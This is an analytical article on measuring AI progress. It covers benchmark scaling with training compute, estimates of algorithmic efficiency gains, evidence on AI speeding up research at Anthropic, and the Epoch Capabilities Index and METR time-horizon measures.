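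Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted a curve to each of the first three periods, intending 98% of models to fall on or below it, and tested it on the next period. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of later models on or below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%.

This result is weaker than it may appear. No more than 100% of models can fall below a curve, so the error can never exceed plus two points, and a curve that was much too high would still pass. An error of minus two points would mean that twice as many models as intended had scored above the curve.

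To catch curves that were too high, Zhang and colleagues also measured how far scores were from the curve, using the same lopsided penalty as in the fitting. This measure was stable on the same four benchmarks. Averaged over all six, the S-curve's penalty on later models was 0.0049, only about a fifth lower than the 0.0062 for a flat line that ignored compute.

The test also covered only compute levels that appeared in both periods. It shows that a curve can stay valid for several months while methods change, but not that it can predict the scores of models larger than any in the data.

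Mathematics was the main exception. Later models beat the earlier curve on MATH Level 5 more often than expected, and IFEval showed a smaller shift of the same kind. Among about 2,400 additional models released between April 2024 and March 2026, the leaderboard curves still marked the upper limit on the other benchmarks, but some newer models, mostly those trained with a lot of compute, exceeded it in mathematics.

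In a separate fit based on model size and date, the attainable score on MATH Level 5 for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 0.03 at the start of the data to 0.94 at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 0.15 to only 0.52, and larger models kept a clear advantage. Training a 13-billion-parameter model on about 13 trillion tokens uses 10^24 FLOP. The figure of 0.54 for mathematics at that level of compute comes from a curve fitted to older and newer models together, so it is probably too low for a new model. The next section examines how much of this progress comes from better methods.

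### Why the best scores are more regular than base-model scores

Base models with more compute often scored lower than base models with less. The best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. The fitted curve can't show this difference because its formula doesn't allow the curve to fall, but Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared how often each kind of score fell as compute rose.

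Part of the explanation is that a base model may have an ability that a test fails to detect. It has learned to continue text, so it may ignore an instruction or present its answer in the wrong form. One developer may also have included many more worked mathematics problems in its training data than another. Post-training can correct some of these differences. Consistent with this, it helped most on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, where base models were far below the curve. They were already close to it on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge.

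Selection also makes the best scores more regular, because they come from many attempts and the failed ones barely affect them. In the first three months of 2025 alone, the leaderboard data included 197 models built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. A base model, by contrast, has only one score, which includes all the peculiarities of its training.

Poor tuning can also obscure the relationship between training compute and pre-training loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained small models with different hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how much to adjust the weights at each step. When they kept the best of only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 the law was clear, and with 256 it was accurate. The law describes what compute can achieve with good settings.

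Curves of the best benchmark score against training compute may underestimate what more compute makes possible. Few people can afford to fine-tune the largest models, so the best scores for those models may reflect fewer attempts.

### Saturation, frontier models and contamination

The link with compute can also disappear as a benchmark ages. Zhang and colleagues found that six tests from an older version of the leaderboard had all saturated by the third of four periods. More compute then brought little or no improvement in the best scores, except on MMLU. The researchers suspected that the tests were too old or that contamination was severe.

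Among frontier models, including closed ones, the best scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, clearly rose with training compute. Scores on MATH Level 5 and on practice versions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, showed no such pattern. This sample was much smaller than the leaderboard's, and any imputed compute figures in it would make the GPQA relationship look closer than it is.

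High mathematics scores might also come from contamination, so Zhang and colleagues tested for it using the 2025 AIME. Models released before the competition could not have trained on its questions, but later ones could. All the models came out after MATH-500, an older test, so contamination there could affect both groups. They fitted this equation:

log-odds of AIME score = α + β × log-odds of MATH-500 score + γ × (1 if released after the AIME, otherwise 0)

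If later models had seen the AIME questions, they should do better on the AIME than expected from their MATH-500 scores, which would make γ positive. Among 90 models with comparable MATH-500 scores, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). There was no clear sign of contamination, though the test could easily have missed a modest amount. Even a significant result would have been ambiguous, because newer training methods might improve performance on hard competition problems more than on the easier ones in MATH-500.

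## How much progress comes from compute and how much from better methods?

Better methods have cut the training compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of roughly 3 to 6 a year, according to two of the main estimates. Training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, so both have contributed a lot to progress. It is harder to work out how much each contributed, because some of the most important methods help more when a developer has more compute.

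### Effective compute

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing models that perform equally well but date from different years. Suppose one developer needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain score in 2023, and another reached the same score in 2024 with 3 × 10^24. Training methods would then have become three times as efficient in that year.

Effective compute treats this gain as if it were extra hardware:

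effective compute = training compute × gain in efficiency since the baseline year

If the largest training run grew from 9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023 to 4.5 × 10^25 in 2024, training compute rose fivefold. If better methods also made each FLOP three times as effective, effective compute rose 15-fold, to 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP measured against 2023 methods. Because the two factors multiply, analysts often use logarithms to divide the credit. This attributes ln 5 / ln 15, or 59%, of the growth to compute and the other 41% to methods.

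The most direct way to measure the gain from better methods is to train old and new designs and compare them. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Retraining many large language models would be very expensive, so most estimates for language models fit a formula to models that others have already trained.

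### Estimates from past models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted such a formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's loss on standard collections of text. They adapted Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, leaving out the floor because their data could not pin it down:

L = (A / N^α) × e^(−at) + (B / D^β) × e^(−bt)

Here t is the number of years since the baseline, and the constants a and b measure how quickly better methods reduce the two parts of the loss. A later model with the same N and D therefore has a lower loss, as though it had more parameters and more data. Compute is about 6ND, so the growth factor for effective compute is the product of the growth factors for effective parameters and effective data.

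"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" gives a best estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a reduction by a factor of 2.7 a year (often rounded to 3), with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate covers only pre-training. It also counts better data as better methods, because the formula does not separate the effect of cleaner text from the effect of an algorithm that learns more from the same text.

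Ho and colleagues extended the trend over 2014 to 2023 and calculated that methods became 22,000 times as efficient while training compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in training compute accounted for 58% of the growth in effective compute.

They also divided the credit with Shapley values, a technique from game theory that adds the factors in every possible order and averages what each contributes. Suppose more compute alone would cut a model's error from 100 to 50, better methods alone would cut it to 80, and both together would cut it to 40. Compute removes 50 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second. Its average contribution is 45 of the total 60 points, or 75%.

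| Comparison | More parameters and data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Early recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Early recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) were a common design before the transformer. Better methods account for a smaller share of the progress in the later comparisons, but their rate of improvement did not clearly fall. Their share may have shrunk just because compute grew faster.

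No model in the dataset directly showed a 22,000-fold gain. Developers also adopted new methods while scaling up, which makes the effects of methods and scale hard to separate statistically. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) reports that a 2025 analysis by Whitfill suggests correcting for this could reduce the estimated total by about a factor of ten.

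Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around part of this problem by first measuring what compute does when methods stay the same. They had combined scores on 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model, and they compared models of different sizes that shared a training recipe:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much compute raises capability, and b rises as methods improve. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The central estimates were 0.168 for k and 0.297 for Δb, which give a factor of about 6 a year.

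This estimate is very uncertain because only three families had enough data, with four models each. The slopes for Llama and Llama 2 gave factors of 5 and 4 a year, but the flatter slope for Llama 3.1 gave 20, because a flatter slope means that compute explains less of the progress and methods explain more. Across the three families, the uncertainty range was 1 to 50. Benchmark scores also reflect post-training, which may be one reason the central figure is higher than in the 2024 study. However, the ranges overlap so much that the two rates may not differ.

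### Shared methods and "secret sauce"

Some methods spread through the whole industry and others stay inside one company. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this regression to the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for random guessing:

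log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect captures methods that everyone shares, and the developer effect captures a company's lasting advantage. The remainder reflects features specific to one model, such as its fine-tuning or a focus on certain subjects.

A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so any other effect of size x is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(x/0.79). The effect for the last of three periods was 0.69 higher than for the first, so shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5.

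| Source of difference | Comparison | Equivalent factor in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Shared methods | Last period and first period | 7.5 |
| Developer | DeepSeek and small developers | 2.3 |
| Developer | Microsoft and small developers | about 60 |
| Individual model | 90th and 10th percentiles, allowing for developer and period | 41 |
| Training compute itself | 95th and 5th percentiles | 1,321 |

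The 41-fold spread means that two models released by one company in the same period can differ greatly in the scores they achieve for their compute. On MATH Level 5 the spread was 186-fold, perhaps because some developers trained their models specifically for mathematics. The estimated advantages of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI over small developers were not statistically significant, so the study does not show that the best-known closed companies have proprietary methods that get more from compute.

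The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 1.6 years apart, so a 7.5-fold gain works out to roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the 2024 estimate from text prediction. But the effect for the middle period was 0.70, slightly higher than for the last one. Taken literally, these estimates mean that shared methods improved a great deal in late 2023 and then stopped.

The estimated gain from methods also depends heavily on which models the regression includes. For the 122 models from major developers, the estimate is 2.2, which is not statistically distinguishable from no gain. Splitting those models at the median compute gives 1.7 for the lower half and 51 for the upper half. A tenfold increase in compute raises the fitted log-odds by 1.10 in the lower half and 0.47 in the upper half. Errors in the upper half's compute figures could have flattened its slope and inflated the estimated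 gain from methods.

### Why compute matters more at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Developer and period together explained another 21%, and the remaining 47% was specific to individual models. At the frontier, however, they attributed 80–90% of performance to compute.

The two results are compatible because the frontier comparison covers a much larger difference in compute. Two models picked at random may differ in compute by a factor of ten, which corresponds to a difference of 0.79 in log-odds. A 41-fold difference in efficiency corresponds to 1.3, enough to reverse their ranking. Many of the models are also fine-tuned from the same base models. The leaderboard data included 770 versions of only 211 base models, and each version was assigned its base model's compute, so compute could not explain any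 difference among versions of the same base model.

To measure progress at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of their first period, Llama 2-70B, with the best of their last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, and they estimated that compute rose 5,000-fold.

| Source | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
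| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

On these figures, compute alone accounts for more than the whole rise. The 80–90% figure instead measures compute's share of each model's level of performance (77% for Llama 2-70B and 88% for GPT-4.5). That share depends on an arbitrary starting point, because the logarithm of compute has no natural zero, so the change between two models is easier to interpret.

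### Was GPT-4.5 really 5,000 times larger?

The 5,000-fold increase is not plausible. Mertens and colleagues put Llama 2-70B at 10^23.9 FLOP and GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6, or 4 × 10^27. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100 chips would need more than three years to do that much computation. Their GPT-4.5 figure is nearly nine times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, released the same month, and about four times the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra, a much later model.

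The estimate came from Life Architect, a website that publishes guesses about the parameters and training data of closed models. Mertens and colleagues acknowledged that these figures were very uncertain. At OpenAI's old rate of 100-fold more compute per generation, a model half a generation beyond GPT-4 would use about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. With that figure and the same slope, compute would account for 1.9 of the 2.5 points of log-odds and would still be the largest factor. If the figures for other closed models are also too high, however, the true slope is probably steeper.

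As a check, Mertens and colleagues removed the 16 models with figures from Life Architect. That left DeepSeek V3 as the best model in the last period, at 73.2% and 10^25.8 FLOP, and compute contributed 1.5 to the log-odds. They concluded that compute still dominated. Their table repeats the earlier total rise in log-odds of 2.5, but the rise calculated from the two scores is only 1.8.

DeepSeek V3's compute figure seems to be wrong too. It matches the 6ND rule only if N includes all 671 billion parameters, but this mixture-of-experts model uses only 37 billion for each token. If N counts only those active parameters, the rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for 14.8 trillion training tokens, about four times the compute of Llama 2-70B. Compute would then contribute about 0.5 of the 1.8 points, and better methods and other differences would explain most of the improvement. The conclusion about the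 frontier therefore depends on which model comes last and on a few doubtful compute figures.

Below the frontier, better methods clearly matter a great deal, but compute figures can exaggerate their effect. The least compute a major developer used to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training the smaller one on the larger one's outputs, and the Minitron figure appears to cover only that step, not the training of the larger model.

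The study also excludes ten reasoning models, because its data do not include the compute they use to answer questions. Adding them lowered the estimated contribution of training compute to frontier progress, though compute remained the largest factor. The sample ends in March 2025, so the study cannot show what has driven the frontier since then.

### Methods that work better at scale

The estimates so far assume that a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by replacing individual improvements in a small modern transformer with older versions and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, reduced it by a factor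 of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate reductions.

Even with generous allowances for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenization, the total gain was only 76-fold, about 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the gap widened with scale. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a lower one, it needed 29 times as much. This happens when the two designs follow scaling laws with different exponents. If the LSTM's loss above the floor falls as C^(−a) and the transformer's falls as C^(−b), with b larger than a, the saving from switching grows as:

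C^(1 − a/b)

Here C is the compute of the LSTM that the transformer matches. Switching from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size to Hoffmann and colleagues' advice also helps more in larger runs. The two recommendations lead to similar efficiency at the small scales where Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments, but they diverge at larger scales.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the scale they assumed for notable models in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better balance of parameters and data 3.7, and improvements that did not depend on scale 2.6. The combined gain is a factor of about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it, measured in logarithms.

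Gundlach and colleagues report a total gain 6.5 times smaller than the earlier study's 22,000. But their total covers 2012 to 2023, while the earlier one starts in 2014. At the earlier study's rate of 2.8 times a year, the gain over all eleven years would be about 93,000, or 28 times theirs. The annual rates are closer, at 2.1 times for Gundlach and colleagues and 2.8 for the earlier study.

The extrapolation is also long, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction. However, few people have studied how to scale up LSTMs, and better settings might have made them look more efficient.

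Mertens and colleagues' data are inconclusive on whether better methods help more at larger scale. If they do, each tenfold increase in compute should add more to the score as methods improve. The fitted gain per tenfold increase rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but this rise was not statistically significant.

### Why there is no single correct percentage

In a hypothetical example, a transformer trained with 10^18 FLOP matches an LSTM trained with ten times as much compute, and this advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. The table lists each model's effective compute, which is the amount of compute an LSTM would need to match it.

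| Design | Trained with 10^18 FLOP | Trained with 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 10^18 | 10^22 |
| Transformer | 10^19 | 1.6 × 10^24 |

A developer that goes from the small LSTM to the large transformer gains 6.2 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Compute accounts for 4 of those 6.2 (65%) if the developer scales up the LSTM before changing the design, and 5.2 (84%) if it changes the design first. Shapley values would give the average, 74%, but that is only a convention for dividing a gain that required both changes.

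In this example, a developer that already uses transformers and raises its compute tenfold will appear to have doubled its efficiency relative to an LSTM, even if nobody has invented anything. A chart of efficiency over time would show this as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues describe a realistic case, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' efficiency advantage grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at a factor of two when measured against ordinary transformers.

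A percentage split therefore applies only to a particular pair of models, baseline and way of sharing credit. It also doesn't predict what would happen if compute stopped growing. Scale-dependent methods would stop delivering larger gains, so measured algorithmic progress would slow too. Small developers already benefit less from algorithmic progress. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods might have improved about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

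*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this dependence:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute. If both equal 100, raising A to 1,000 changes nothing until T grows as well. The paper offers another explanation for the results of Gundlach and colleagues. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If so, slower compute growth might lead them to look for methods that work at the existing scale, and progress would slow less than the formula implies.

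### Is AI speeding up research on methods?

Methods could also improve faster if AI does more of the research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated this at Anthropic in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing.

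Using Anthropic's own version of the ECI, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Progress was already fast in the earlier period. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score had nearly doubled in April 2024. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

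Other ways of analysing the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate. Scores from unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

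*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

If these conclusions are right, progress in methods must have sped up by more than a factor of two. For example, if compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. If scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, they would rise twice as fast only if effective compute grew 15², or 225-fold, a year. With compute still growing fivefold, methods would have to improve 45-fold a year, which is about 3.5 times the old pace on a log scale. The required speed-up would be smaller if methods had already been contributing more than compute.

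Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much credit because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. This compute is separate from the final training run, so it could have grown quickly even if training compute did not. Tadepalli uses a model in which the pace of progress in methods is proportional to:

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

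If AI quadruples research labour, the pace of progress rises by a factor of 4^0.55, or 2.1. If the company also quadruples its R&D compute, the pace rises fourfold, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a log scale. Hiring more people would reduce AI's share further. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share is below half. But if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, some of the compute's contribution could count as an effect of AI.

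The amount of code that AI writes is a less direct measure. After Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in code output, Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate its effect on research. If coding had taken half of researchers' time, their total output would rise by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, under a standard economic model. By Tadepalli's formula, progress would then be only 1.8 times as fast if R&D compute stayed the same. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's assumptions.

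Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier risk report and found that it revealed little, partly because of its small sample and question framing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* instead estimates how much of the company's research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. However, Anthropic's own models did the rating, and a larger share does not by itself show how much faster the work went.

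Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it by observing or expecting progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, if the cause is plausibly AI and not growth in compute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July were already past the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that it already had. Anthropic amended the filing on 10 November to state that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed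 from current ones.

In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median probability of 20% that effective compute would grow at three times its previous pace by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. METR's central estimate of the acceleration is somewhat below threefold and covers only Anthropic, but METR considered a threefold acceleration possible.

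## How are many benchmarks combined into one measure of the frontier?

Models have improved too much since 2023 for any one benchmark to measure the whole change, so analysts combine results from many tests. Epoch AI fits a single capability score to each model's results on dozens of benchmarks. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The two methods use similar statistics and imply a similar pace of progress.

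### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT-2 and the original GPT, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much more capable. In their other example, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense in which a model works out what a pronoun refers to.

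Many benchmarks go from too hard to too easy for AI models within a couple of years. Measuring a longer trend means linking successive benchmarks, which requires knowing how much harder each one is than the last.

### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Ho and colleagues estimate the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together, a method they call stitching. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows a sigmoid:

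score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, so α × (C − D) is the log-odds of the score. C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α determines how quickly the score rises with capability. It is steep if the questions are similarly hard and shallow if the benchmark mixes easy and hard ones.

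Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at C = 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 4, GPT-4's log-odds would be 4 × (1.60 − 2.0), or −1.6, which gives a score of 17%. GPT-5's would be 4 × (2.65 − 2.0), or 2.6, which gives 93%. The table adds an easier and a harder benchmark with the same slope.

| Difficulty | GPT-4's score | GPT-5's score | Gap |
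|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 100% | 1 point |
| 2.0 | 17% | 93% | 76 points |
| 3.5 | 0.05% | 3% | 3 points |

The difference in capability is 1.05 in every row, but only the benchmark of middling difficulty makes it obvious.

Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. Suppose an old model was tested only on the two easier of three benchmarks, and a new one only on the hardest. If a third model was tested on all three, its scores help show how much the benchmarks differ in difficulty, and therefore how much the old and new models differ in capability.

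The real dataset had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which used a consistent setup, and others came from outside sources, which often did not. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models would do little to link the tests. They then estimated a capability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

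Scores alone cannot determine all of these numbers. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties and halving all the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. In the example above, 2 × (3.2 − 4.0) is still −1.6. To choose one solution, Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1.

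The zero point therefore has no deeper meaning. Under the formula, a model with a capability of 0 should score 50% on WinoGrande, which is no better than random guessing because each question has two possible answers. The formula also doesn't account for guessing. Ho and colleagues relax the assumption about the curve's shape in an appendix.

The difficulty estimates are least reliable for the newest benchmarks. Nearly all models do badly on them at first, so the data come from the flat bottom of the sigmoid, where a moderately hard test and an extremely hard one produce similar scores. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these tests.

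### What the stitched scores show

The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so the method doesn't force capability to rise steadily over time. Still, the capability of models that set a new record when released rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's rise is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ten best models at the time were within about 0.2 units of each other, or four to five months of progress at that rate.

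A long series of scores might also show whether progress has sped up. To test this, Ho and colleagues simulated data in which capability suddenly began to grow twice as fast. With moderate noise, and when the acceleration affected all models, their procedure detected the change within two or three months. But it also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration, and in up to 54% under some conditions. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

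### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the stitching method to continually updated data and publishes the results as the ECI. It stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These models were 0.84 units apart in the 2025 paper, so one of the original units equals about 24 ECI points. Growth of 0.55 units a year is therefore about 13 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI reports for the frontier since September 2024.

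| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Claude Fable 5 had the highest score among models released by the end of July 2026, but its lead was too small to be strong evidence that it was the best model. GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were within 1.5 points of it, and each of the four scores has an interval about six points wide. At 14 points a year, six points is about five months of progress. The index is much better for measuring the frontier's progress over two years than for identifying the best model in a given month.

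Differences between ECI scores are meaningful but ratios are not, because Epoch AI chose the two values that fix the scale. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but it would be 40% higher if Epoch AI had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 50 and GPT-5's to 70. Likewise, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C.

On a benchmark with the slope used in the example above, a gain of 10 ECI points multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 5.4, whatever the starting point. A 10-point gain is therefore the same size anywhere on the scale in terms of test results, but it may not make a model more useful by the same amount each time. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability is a true interval scale, on which one extra unit always represents the same degree of improvement. Each measures something related to capability, but one unit could represent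 more improvement in some parts of the scale than in others. If Lewis is right, a straight line on the ECI chart shows steady progress on benchmarks, but it does not show whether capability itself is growing steadily, speeding up or slowing down.

### METR's time horizon

METR tries to measure capability in a unit people already understand. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert takes to complete the task, not the time the AI takes.

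Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR built the version it introduced in January 2026. METR assembled 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a simple classifier. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR recruited software engineers and timed their attempts, typically about four per task. It took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If three engineers succeeded in one, two and four hours, for example, the length would be the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get valid timings, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

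AI models then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each model, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(t)

Here t is the task's length for a human, and each doubling of t lowers the log-odds by b. The model has an even chance when the log-odds are zero, so its 50% time horizon is 2^(a/b). For an imaginary model with a = 4.8 and b = 0.6, and with t in minutes, the curve gives these results:

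| Length of task for a human | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 3.6 | 97% |
| 64 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 256 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 1,024 minutes | −1.2 | 23% |

This model has a 50% time horizon of 256 minutes, or just over four hours. METR also publishes 80% horizons, and this model's would be 52 minutes. So a model with a four-hour horizon can't necessarily do four hours of an engineer's work reliably, and it may still succeed at some longer tasks.

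*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put o3's horizon at around 110 minutes. It found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with new tasks and new testing software. Most new estimates were within the uncertainty intervals of the old ones.

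The latest figures are from November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old seven-month rate. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, so reaching 27 hours by November 2026 took 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. This is a little slower than METR's trend, which is fitted to many models and does not have to pass through the first and last of them.

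### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR has found it harder to measure models as they improve, partly because its tasks were too short. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. If a model completes most of them, its 50% point (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) is near or beyond the longest tasks, so METR has to extend the fitted curve past most of its data.

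The resulting uncertainty can be large. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives three reasons for the noise. The benchmark was nearly saturated, it had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and METR had more often guessed how long the long tasks take humans. Cotra, who works at METR, still found the result informative. In January 2026, after METR had measured a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The estimate for Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks.

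Timing people on longer tasks is also expensive, because four successful attempts at a 27-hour task would take more than 100 hours of skilled work. Comparison with people also becomes less informative as models overtake them. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans tested on METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

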